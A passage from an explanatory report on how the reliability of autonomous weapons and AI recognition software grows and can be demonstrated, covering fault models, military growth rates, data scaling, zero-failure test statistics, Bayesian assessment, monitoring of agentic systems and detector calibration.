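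A simple pattern of rare faults reproduces the growth rate of the drone fleet. Suppose that a system has 10 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 hours, 40 that do so once in 1,000 hours, 160 once in 10,000 hours, and so on. Each group has four times as many faults as the one before, but each fault causes failures a tenth as often, so the group causes 0.4 times as many failures. By 1,000 hours, people have found and fixed nearly all of the first 10 faults and many of the next 40. Ten times as much use clears roughly one more group and leaves 0.4 of the failure rate, the same 2.5-fold cut as before. A system with fewer rare faults relative to common ones would improve faster.

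In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out the worst that such leftover faults can do. Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate of *λᵢ* per hour, and that engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it is still there after *t* hours is exp(−*λᵢt*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

*λᵢ* exp(−*λᵢt*)

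This is small when *λᵢ* is large, because the fault has almost certainly gone, and small when *λᵢ* is tiny, because the fault hardly ever matters. It is largest when *λᵢ* = 1/*t*. After 1,000 hours, the most troublesome remaining faults are those that strike about once in 1,000 hours. Putting 1/*t* into the expression gives 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.718, so a system that began with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most

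*N* / (*et*)

If a system starts with 100 faults, its expected failure rate is at most one failure per 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use, and one per 272 hours after 10,000 hours.

This limit falls tenfold when use grows tenfold, much faster than the drone fleet improves, because Bishop and Bloomfield assume a fixed number of faults that people gradually remove, while the pattern of ever rarer groups has an endless supply. For software that recognises objects in a war, an endless supply seems closer to the truth, at least for a long time. Its mistakes come from unusual scenes, which nobody can count in advance, and a neural network has no list of faulty lines of code that people could fix one by one.

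Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several sets of records. In a laboratory experiment on programs with 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the limit required. Telephone exchanges in service sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, and occasionally did worse than it. However, for the field data they set *N* at 1.5 times the number of faults already discovered. The makers of a new weapon have no such record. If their *N* is too low by a factor of five, the limit will be five times too optimistic.

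### Growth rates in military programmes

The Department of Defense has collected growth rates from past programmes. The last column below converts them into the amount of use that halves the failure rate.

| Type of system | Median growth rate | Range | Use needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot systems (missiles) | 0.47 | 0.27–0.64 | 4.4 times as much (3 to 13) |
| Systems measured by time or distance | 0.32 | 0.23–0.53 | 8.7 times as much (4 to 20) |

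Duane suggested 0.5 as a universal value, but the Department of Defense now calls that unrealistic. At the median of 0.32, each doubling of use cuts the failure rate by 20 percent. Wright's figure for aircraft labour is the same, but this is probably a coincidence, since failure rates and labour fall for different reasons.

Failure rates for drones at the front may well fall more slowly than this. The handbook covers the development phase, when engineers usually have the failed equipment and a budget for finding out what went wrong. The figures are also of little use for judging software on its own. According to EverySpec, an online library of standards, the 2009 edition of the handbook was not intended to cover the planning and testing of software reliability growth. It included software failures only when they occurred during a system's tests.

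Fixes are also imperfect. On average, a fix removes about 70 percent of the failure rate of the fault it addresses, with a range from 55 to 85 percent across systems, though the Department of Defense notes that software fixes may do better. Managers leave some faults alone altogether, for example those in commercial parts whose design they do not control. These two limits set a ceiling:

highest time between failures = initial time between failures / (1 − *s* × *d*)

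Here *s* is the share of the initial failure rate that engineers try to fix, and *d* is the fraction of that share that their fixes remove. With *s* at 0.95 and *d* at 0.70, the time between failures can at most triple. If the drones in the example began at one failure per five hours, they would never do better than one per 15 hours, so they could not reach the later rows of their table. To improve further, engineers would have to return to faults they had already treated or redesign the system. A cheap drone built around a bought-in camera, computing module and object detector could have a much lower *s*. With *s* at 0.6 and the same *d*, the time between failures would less than double.

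At a growth rate of 0.4, starting with half the failure rate has the same effect as multiplying the test hours by 5.7. The National Research Council quotes a 2008 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as calling sound systems engineering from the beginning the single most important step against high failure rates. American systems have typically entered growth testing with about 30 percent of their target time between failures. The Department of Defense blames such low starting points for the large share of systems that later missed their reliability thresholds in operational tests.

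The National Research Council found that perceived urgency often leads the military to field systems that have not demonstrated adequate reliability. That finding concerns American programmes with years of development behind them, and an army already fighting has stronger reasons to hurry.

### What more training data buys

Developers of neural networks have a learning curve of their own, which plots a model's error against the amount of training data or computation. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured such curves at Waymo. They trained 84 networks, the largest about 130 times the size of the smallest, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. From five seconds of traffic, a network predicts how eight road users will move over the next eleven. Its loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives a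 lower probability to what really happened. When the team increased the computation, *C*, and chose the best network size for each budget, the loss followed

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞

with *b* negative. The last term is a floor that more computation would not remove. The floor may come from real unpredictability in how people drive, but the team could not rule out other causes, such as too little data or details lost between the car's sensors and the network.

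Extra computation also has to be divided well between a larger network and more training examples. The team found that results are best when the network grows about one and a half times as fast as the number of examples, on a logarithmic scale. With ten times the computation, this means a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples.

Predicting traffic is easier than driving in it, because a driver's mistakes change what happens next. The Waymo team therefore let the networks drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had in the same situation. Failures also fell as a power law towards a floor. Of these curves, this one is the closest to a failure rate, although it counts an overcautious drive the same as a crash.

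*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which compared five models trained on different amounts of data, gives a less encouraging result. With more data, the error in copying recorded human routes fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with a correlation of −0.963, but driving performance in a simulator did not improve indefinitely. Five data points are also rather few for establishing a scaling law. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models trained to copy human drivers did improve in simulated driving with more data, but their performance approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

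Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies failed to find a link between prediction and driving because they compared models with different designs and sizes. That objection applies less to the 2024 work, which deliberately varied the amount of data. The findings more likely differ because Waymo enlarged its networks along with the data, though this has not been established. A network of fixed size can become unable to learn from new examples. This would matter for drones, whose small computers limit the size of the network. Steckler cites studies suggesting that the type of detection model usually fielded on drones has largely stopped improving on the leading benchmarks.

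A training curve compares separate networks, each tested on the same fixed set of unseen cases, whereas a reliability curve follows one system through its service life, with its worn parts, tired crews and partial fixes. An hour of service counts toward the training curve only if its data is used for training, and the thousandth hour over the same field adds almost nothing. Even a large gain in recognition may improve the whole system only slightly. If half of a drone's failed missions are due to lost navigation and half to wrong classification, halving the classification errors cuts the failures by only a quarter.

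No armed force appears to have published a reliability growth curve for an autonomous weapon. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) reviews ways of testing such systems, mainly vehicles, and suggests that teams could apply traditional reliability analysis if they collected performance data throughout development. It also warns that the enormous number of possible situations makes accurate estimates difficult. For now, anyone who draws such a curve for an autonomous weapon is basing its shape on curves for missiles, vehicles and conventional software.

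### Missing reports and incomplete fixes

The formulas so far assume that people notice and report the failures. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if engineers correct a fault only after several failures, the limit they derive for the failure rate is multiplied by the number of failures needed. If only one failure in five leads to a fix, the drone fleet's failure rate falls as if the fleet had flown a fifth of its hours. After 1,000 hours, the fleet fails once every 11 hours instead of once every 21.

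Poor reporting can also produce a learning curve where no learning has happened. Suppose crews report nine of every ten failures during the first month, while the system is new and engineers are visiting, and three of every ten a year later. The recorded failure rate falls by two-thirds although the system fails as often as before. Steckler recommends that the US military set up feedback mechanisms that reward candour. These would help because a crew that expects blame for losing a drone has a reason to attribute the loss to jamming.

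When the reports do arrive, more data will correct only some of the failures. A drone that mistakes a snow-covered tank for a shed can learn from more pictures of snow-covered tanks, but more pictures of a farmhouse won't show it who is in the cellar. Engineers who keep retraining it on cases like the farmhouse will be working on a fault with a *d* close to zero, and they may not realise this until several versions have failed to improve.

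### Regressions and the seesaw effect

In conventional software, an engineer can often correct one faulty rule without changing the others. Bishop and Bloomfield likewise assume that removing one fault has no effect on the rest, though they allow for an occasional bad correction that introduces a new fault, which engineers then have to find. If every ten fixes introduce three new faults, a system that began with 100 will have had about 143 in total by the time engineers have fixed them all (100 / 0.7). If every ten fixes introduce eight, the total is 500, and if they introduce ten, the work never ends.

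A neural network makes such regressions more likely because it stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. Retraining it on examples of wrecks changes parameters that it also uses to recognise working tanks. Nobody can tell from the changed parameters which other outputs will be affected, so developers have to find out by testing.

Some autonomous vehicles crashed more often after training on crash data. Engineers call this a seesaw effect, because the vehicles get better at handling rare dangerous events but worse at ordinary driving. Crash recordings contain far more emergencies than normal traffic does, so a network trained heavily on them learns to treat slight signs of danger as the start of an accident and swerves when it should stay in its lane.

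Because emergencies are rare, retraining that makes a car safer in emergencies but less safe in ordinary traffic can increase total crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 100 emergencies in a million traffic situations. At first it crashes in half of the emergencies and in one of every 100,000 ordinary situations, for a total of 50 + 10 = 60 crashes. After retraining, it crashes in a fifth of the emergencies but in five of every 100,000 ordinary situations, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70. Testers who examine only the emergencies would see crashes fall by 60 percent and miss the overall increase.

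Developers who retrain a weapon's detector on hundreds of tanks that it missed under camouflage netting will probably raise the share it finds. But the detector may also learn to treat netting as a sign of a tank, and so mistake netted farm machinery and orchards for tanks. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing the new examples with many ordinary ones, and by testing every new version on a permanent collection of old cases before release. However, that collection contains only situations someone thought to keep, and the tests take longer as it grows, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to release weekly updates.

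Retraining also bundles many corrections into one release. The Department of Defense expects fixes delayed until the end of a test phase to be less effective, because no testing remains in that phase to reveal which ones failed or caused new problems. If the drone is already in the field, the next chance to discover those problems is in combat.

### New conditions and new generations

A growth curve applies to the conditions in which the experience was gained. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that is first tested in the cold. Testers fix the faults they find, then run the system in the heat, where it is less reliable even though it has fewer faults. The panel considers giving each environment its own curve, though it presents this as a somewhat extreme idea.

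For software, Bishop and Bloomfield predict a saw-tooth pattern. Each time people use a program in a new way, they reach previously unused parts of it, so the failure rate jumps and then declines again. They think this explains some of the poor results from the telephone exchanges, where failures increased after years of service as the manufacturer installed the equipment at new sites.

The drone fleet can illustrate the size of such a jump. After 1,000 hours it fails once every 21 hours. Suppose that it moves to a new front and that half of its possible faults depend on the local terrain and vehicles. Its experience carries over only for the other half. After its first 100 hours there, the fleet fails about once every 12 hours, not much better than after 200 hours at the old front. A new enemy decoy can have a similar effect even if the fleet doesn't move, and in Ukraine both sides keep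 introducing new decoys.

A good score on a test set can hide all of this, and Ellis and colleagues consider the problem especially serious for government systems in contested environments. An army could also make the opposite mistake and abandon a sound drone. The National Research Council notes that reliability can appear to fall when engineers move from gentle laboratory tests to realistic ones, even though the system is no worse.

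A growth curve assumes that people are still improving the same system. New functions can lower its reliability if their faults outweigh the latest fixes, and after a complete replacement it is unclear how much of the old experience still counts. The Department of Defense allows analysts to restart the curve only if the test conditions expose a new set of faults or the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. Analysts have good reason to be strict, because manufacturers would like to restart a disappointing curve or extend a good one to a product that has hardly flown.

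Learning systems have one advantage here over older weapons, because a new network can train on every recorded mistake of the one it replaces. If engineers strengthen a bracket on one missile, the next model may not have that bracket, but labelled pictures of wrecks remain useful after developers replace a network that confused wrecks with working tanks. The new network will probably make new mistakes too, so developers cannot assume that it will have the old one's failure rate.

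## How much a test without failures proves

Engineers fit a growth curve to the times at which a system failed. But officials deciding whether a new weapon may enter service often have a record of a set number of trials with no failures. Such a record usually proves less than it seems to, and how much it proves depends mostly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a drone has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in every trial, and that one result has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be remarkable luck. By convention, testers rule out every value of *p* that gives the clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left satisfies

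(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but a drone that fails once in every 100 uses has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. That would take 600 to 1,000 days at the 30 to 50 launches a day that Beskrestnov reported for the V2U.

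Good systems often fail such a test. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a drone would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 2,850, so its makers have to build a drone 28 times more reliable than the test can demonstrate.

The rule also assumes that each trial independently samples the conditions of use. Suppose testers make ten flights a day for 30 days, and each day's weather determines whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The 300 flights then provide no more information than 30 independent flights, so the bound is about 10 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

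### One failure, or one update

If one of the 300 trials fails, testers look for the failure rate at which they had a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7 / *n*, so the bound rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent again takes about 474 trials in total, which means 174 more without a failure.

Testers have to plan for that extension in advance. Suppose they accept a drone after 300 clean trials, but also allow it 174 more if it fails exactly once. A drone with a 1 percent failure rate then has two ways to pass, and will pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

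The failure rate testers can claim after an update depends on what they assume about the update. Suppose the drone fails once, in trial 150 of 300, and engineers retrain its detector before the remaining 150 trials, which the new version completes without a failure. If the retraining removed the cause of the failure and did no other harm, testers can ignore the failure, count all 300 trials and claim a failure rate of at most 1 percent. If they assume only that the new version is no worse than the old one, they have to count the failure and can claim at most 1.6 percent. If they assume nothing about the retraining, they can use only the new version's 150 trials and claim at most 2 percent.

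*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes the cautious view for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. According to the paper, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each software version of an autonomous car needs some road testing. A team that manages 100 trials a week and releases a new version every week can therefore never claim a failure rate below 3 percent from trials of the current version alone.

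### Ultra-reliable software

Testing can't practically show that an airliner meets civil aviation's usual requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. The requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini point out.

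They treat the problem as Bayesians, who start with beliefs about an unknown quantity and revise them as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the chance that a program will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but most of the support for the claim then comes from those beliefs. In one of their examples, someone who wants even odds after testing for only 1,000 hours that the system will run for a million without failing essentially has to believe it will before the test begins.

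Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA used classical statistics to reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a computer has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000 of them. Even then, one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

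Butler and Finelli also checked whether reliability growth models could reduce the testing time. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend held.

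Few weapons have to be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Armed forces need sophisticated technology to protect soldiers from the enemy, but simple, conservative designs to protect them from the system's own faults, so they have to trade one against the other. A looser requirement makes testing more practical, though 30,000 trials without a failure is still a lot.

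### From test cars to fleets

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

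That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent means observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years. A test with an 80 percent chance of showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, if they really are, takes 11 billion miles. Tests of more common events need much less driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the minimum for a test with no injuries is 3.9 million miles.

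Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, called the 400-year figure silly in an email discussion in December 2025. He asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing its mass use, and that a fleet the size of Jones's would already be mass use. Jones is right that a large fleet would eventually produce the evidence, but the public would carry the risk in the meantime.

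Civilian fleets have now driven some of the miles required. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) put the total for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, at more than 20 million. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet that caused half as many injuries per mile as human drivers would need about 16 million miles to demonstrate the improvement, and Waymo has driven more than that. Demonstrating the same improvement for deaths would take about 1.1 billion miles. These comparisons also assume that the cars are identical and that neither the cars nor the roads change, which Strigini agrees is normally wrong.

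Most weapons cannot build up evidence in this way. A missile can be fired only once, while a car can be driven again after a successful trial. At an assumed price of $3 million each, 300 firings would cost $900 million and, even if all of them succeeded, would not rule out a 1 percent failure rate. Air-defence systems may also go years between real engagements, and a test range has no enemy trying to deceive them.

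Cheap drones are a partial exception. If all of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones launched in September 2025 had worked correctly, and someone had recorded every outcome, that month's use would have put the failure rate below 0.14 percent. But the software and the conditions at the front would also have had to stay the same all month.

### Simulation and hard cases

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in an input can change the output, and the system's configuration often changes quickly, so testers struggle to generalise from the cases they have tried. The guidebook does not cover systems that only follow written rules, because ordinary software testing applies to them.

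Simulation can provide many more trials. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock called for. But the results are only as good as the simulator's model of the world. Suppose one real situation in 200 contains something the simulator's designers left out, such as smoke that looks like a vehicle on a thermal camera, and a drone fails in half of them. Its real failure rate is at least 1 in 400, but these failures won't appear in simulation, however many flights are run.

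Replaying recorded scenes avoids some of this because the scenes are real, and it can be very fast. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handles one input a day in use and testers could feed it ten a second, they could check it to the one-in-a-billion standard in 1.3 years. A loitering munition that makes one decision to attack per flight is closer to this case than a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. But someone also has to establish whether each answer was correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the answer. For battlefield images, it may be impossible if nobody ever learned, for example, what a truck in the image was carrying.

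Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Suppose that 1 percent of the situations a drone meets are hard and that it never fails in the rest. Then 300 trials in hard situations without a failure put the failure rate there below 1 percent, which puts the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. Random testing would have taken 30,000 trials to reach the same bound.

The saving depends on knowing how common the hard situations are. If they make up 5 percent of the situations on a new front, the same 300 trials support only a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. The saving also depends on the easy situations really being easy. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no measure of stress like the load on a bridge, where carrying twice the normal load shows that the bridge can carry the normal load too. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a detector that copes with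 tanks in fog may still fail on a tank beside a haystack in sunshine.

Hard-case tests are probably more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often the system will fail in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer statistical rules for deciding when to stop such tests and for estimating how much risk remains.

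### Proving parts of a system

With formal methods, engineers describe a program and its requirements in a precise language, then prove mathematically that the program meets the requirements for every possible input. They might prove, for example, that a weapon can never release its warhead unless two separate modules agree. Such a proof covers the rare cases that no affordable number of trials would reach, and the guidebook recommends formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

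Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it from the start. A bought-in object detector with millions of parameters is very far from such a design. More fundamentally, nobody can specify precisely which arrangements of pixels show a tank, so there is no definition of correct detection to verify the detector against. For now, proofs suit the simpler software around the detector.

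Even a correct proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings. Engineers might prove, for example, that a drone never attacks when its computed position is outside a permitted zone. If jamming shifts the computed position by two kilometres, the drone may attack a village outside the zone without contradicting the proof.

Another option is to have two separately written programs check each other. If each fails once in 1,000 scenes, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the failures are unlikely to be independent because some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose each program fails in a random tenth of the hardest 1 percent of scenes and never elsewhere. Each still fails once in 1,000 scenes, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence would imply. Experiments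 with separately written programs did find a gain in reliability, but much less than independence predicts.

### Adding what people knew before the test

A sensible developer knows something about a weapon before testing it, and evidence from its design should reduce the number of trials needed. But it is hard to count that evidence honestly. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate before the test begins, and nobody can justify beliefs that detailed. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a car meets its design target, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

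In their main example, the design target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the least favourable case, a car that misses the target is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is acceptable and needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each clean mile is slight evidence against the worse car, and *n* clean miles multiply the odds by about exp(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ *n*). This factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

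An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence has odds of 1 to 9, must multiply them by 171, and needs 476 million miles. For a weapon with a permitted failure rate of 1 percent and a design target of 0.01 percent, the same calculation gives about 75 trials without a failure for the confident assessor and about 520 for the doubtful one. The rule of three gives 300.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 90 percent starting confidence. An assessor who started at 95 percent would need no trials. Zhao and colleagues want this confidence to rest on evidence people can check, such as a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified, or the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be sound. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all *n* of a developer's earlier projects succeeded, someone with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds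 at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Reaching 90 percent this way takes eight successes out of eight, and few companies have built eight comparable autonomous weapons.

Confidence of this kind also means that a failure adds more to the testing required. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the 90 percent assessor needs about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion miles if there is a single death. In classical statistics, one failure increases the required mileage by only about 60 percent. The difference arises because, in the least favourable case, a car that meets its target almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

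The method can carry evidence over from one version to the next, though less than developers might hope. In one example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. At 99 percent confidence it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, which is more than the original test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a vehicle that moves to new surroundings. The vehicle's earlier record helps, but beyond a certain point a longer record adds little.

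Salako and Muhammad concluded that even conservative analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims if logs record when software failed but not how. A weapon's log would have this flaw if it used the same entry, "failure", for attacking a civilian car and for ignoring a tank. Even detailed logs can't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. When an automated car brakes, analysts have to reconstruct whether it would otherwise have crashed, and they would face the same problem each time a weapon held its fire.

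### Narrower use and monitoring in service

A limited number of trials proves more if commanders use the weapon in fewer conditions. If testers spread 300 trials over 30 combinations of terrain, weather and target, each combination gets ten, and ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. If only three combinations are permitted, each gets 100 trials, and 100 trials without a failure lower that limit to about 3 percent. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers help shape the concept of employment, the plan for how forces will use a system, while developers are still building it.

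Restricting a weapon to the conditions it was tested in protects people only if someone enforces the restriction. If the weapon hasn't been tested in fog, the crew has to notice when fog comes in, and the commander has to hold back a working weapon even while under attack.

Some evidence can come only from service, where commanders can limit the risk by increasing use slowly. After 300 flights without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 91 percent chance that the next 30 will also be free of failures, but only a 50 percent chance for the next 300. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar scheme for automated cars, in which developers extend deployment in stages as safe operation accumulates. Such a scheme works only if reports from the field are reliable.

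Monitoring matters even more for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, which is to use such agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They found eight assumptions behind established methods, such as that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that old test results remain valid, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight.

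An agent's memory is the clearest example, because after a week of work the agent is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. It is then unclear how many of the *n* trials in the rule of three still count. The review relies on documented practice, so it may miss unpublished military methods, and it does not measure how quickly test evidence goes out of date.

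Richard and colleagues think the record cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They think testing could support narrower claims if the methods mature, such as that the system stays within a defined mission or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. They also want officials to set conditions under which test evidence expires and to make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The decision to field a system would then stay open to revision for as long as the system is in use, and commanders would have to be willing to withdraw it when its evidence expired.

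## Laboratory experiments on machines and their operators

Counting successful trials can put an upper bound on a failure rate, but it doesn't reveal what causes the failures. A laboratory experiment sometimes can, because researchers change one condition, such as the viewing angle, and keep the others the same. They have run many such experiments on recognition software, but far fewer on the soldiers who use its output.

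### What recognition software responds to

The main benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar is MSTAR, a public set of images of ten kinds of military vehicle. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground with radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. Under MSTAR's standard conditions, neural networks now score about 99 percent.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such scores. It tested networks on ATRNet-STAR, a larger set that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. With the vehicle removed from the images, accuracy was still 63.3 percent, while random guessing would score about 2.5 percent. The network had learned to use the ground around the vehicle. This can happen when each vehicle is recorded on its own patch of ground, because the patch then identifies the vehicle as well as its shape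 does. In tests on new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

The experiment also varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy depended on the gap to the nearest angle in the training set, not on the number of training angles. If developers collect images at ten angles between 15 and 20 degrees, a view from 45 degrees is still at least 25 degrees from the nearest example. With images at only 15 and 45 degrees, no view between the two is more than 15 degrees from an example.

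More data on some vehicles even made the network worse at recognising others. Accuracy on a vehicle type fell when the training set showed other types, but not that one, from the test angle. The network mostly mistook the missing type for one it had seen from that angle. An army could easily create this problem, since it can photograph its own vehicles from every side but may have only a few pictures of a new enemy launcher. The exact percentages may not carry over from civilian vehicles to military ones.

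Ordinary cameras raise similar concerns. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian pictures may perform poorly on military ones. The most direct figure on camouflage comes from a manufacturer rather than a laboratory. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because all of them are camouflaged.

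### Small computers and bad weather

Steckler's estimate that detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on small onboard computers appears to rest on *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of general-purpose object detectors rather than a trial of drones. Ultralytics, the company that makes the detectors, releases each generation in several sizes. By its published figures, the smallest YOLO11 network scores 39.5 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the largest scores 54.7. Steckler's figure probably comes from a comparison like this one, in which the smallest network scores 28 percent lower than the largest.

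That score, mean average precision, measures how well a detector finds objects, identifies them and draws tight boxes around them, so a score 30 percent lower doesn't mean that a drone misses 30 percent more tanks. The loss could be smaller for a drone, because COCO has 80 categories and a drone's detector may need only a few, or larger if the targets are distant and cover only a few pixels.

Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they do not describe the version American forces used against Iran in 2026. The comparison also depends on whether the analysts had the same images and how long they could look at them. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors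 were false positives and how many were missed targets.

The overall figure also depends on the weather during the test. Suppose that a quarter of the images came from bad conditions and that Maven identified 30 percent of the objects in them correctly. To reach 60 percent overall, it would need 70 percent in good conditions. In a winter when three-quarters of the images came from bad conditions, the same software would score 40 percent.

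### Calibration

Low accuracy does less harm if the software indicates when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, told Defense One about an experimental targeting program. According to Military Times' account of the interview, the program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its own confidence was 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

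A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 90 percent of its answers are correct when its confidence is 90 percent:

*P*(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

To check this, testers sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

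calibration error = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy*_b* − confidence*_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in group *b*, and *n* is the total. If every output of the Air Force program had a confidence of 90 percent, its calibration error would be 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65. An operator who relied on that confidence would expect 10 mistakes in 100 detections but get 75.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A program that is right a quarter of the time and reports a confidence of 25 percent is perfectly calibrated, and a commander could use it to decide where to send a scout. However, good calibration doesn't guarantee useful scores. If a program is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent for every object, its scores don't help anyone separate good detections from bad ones.

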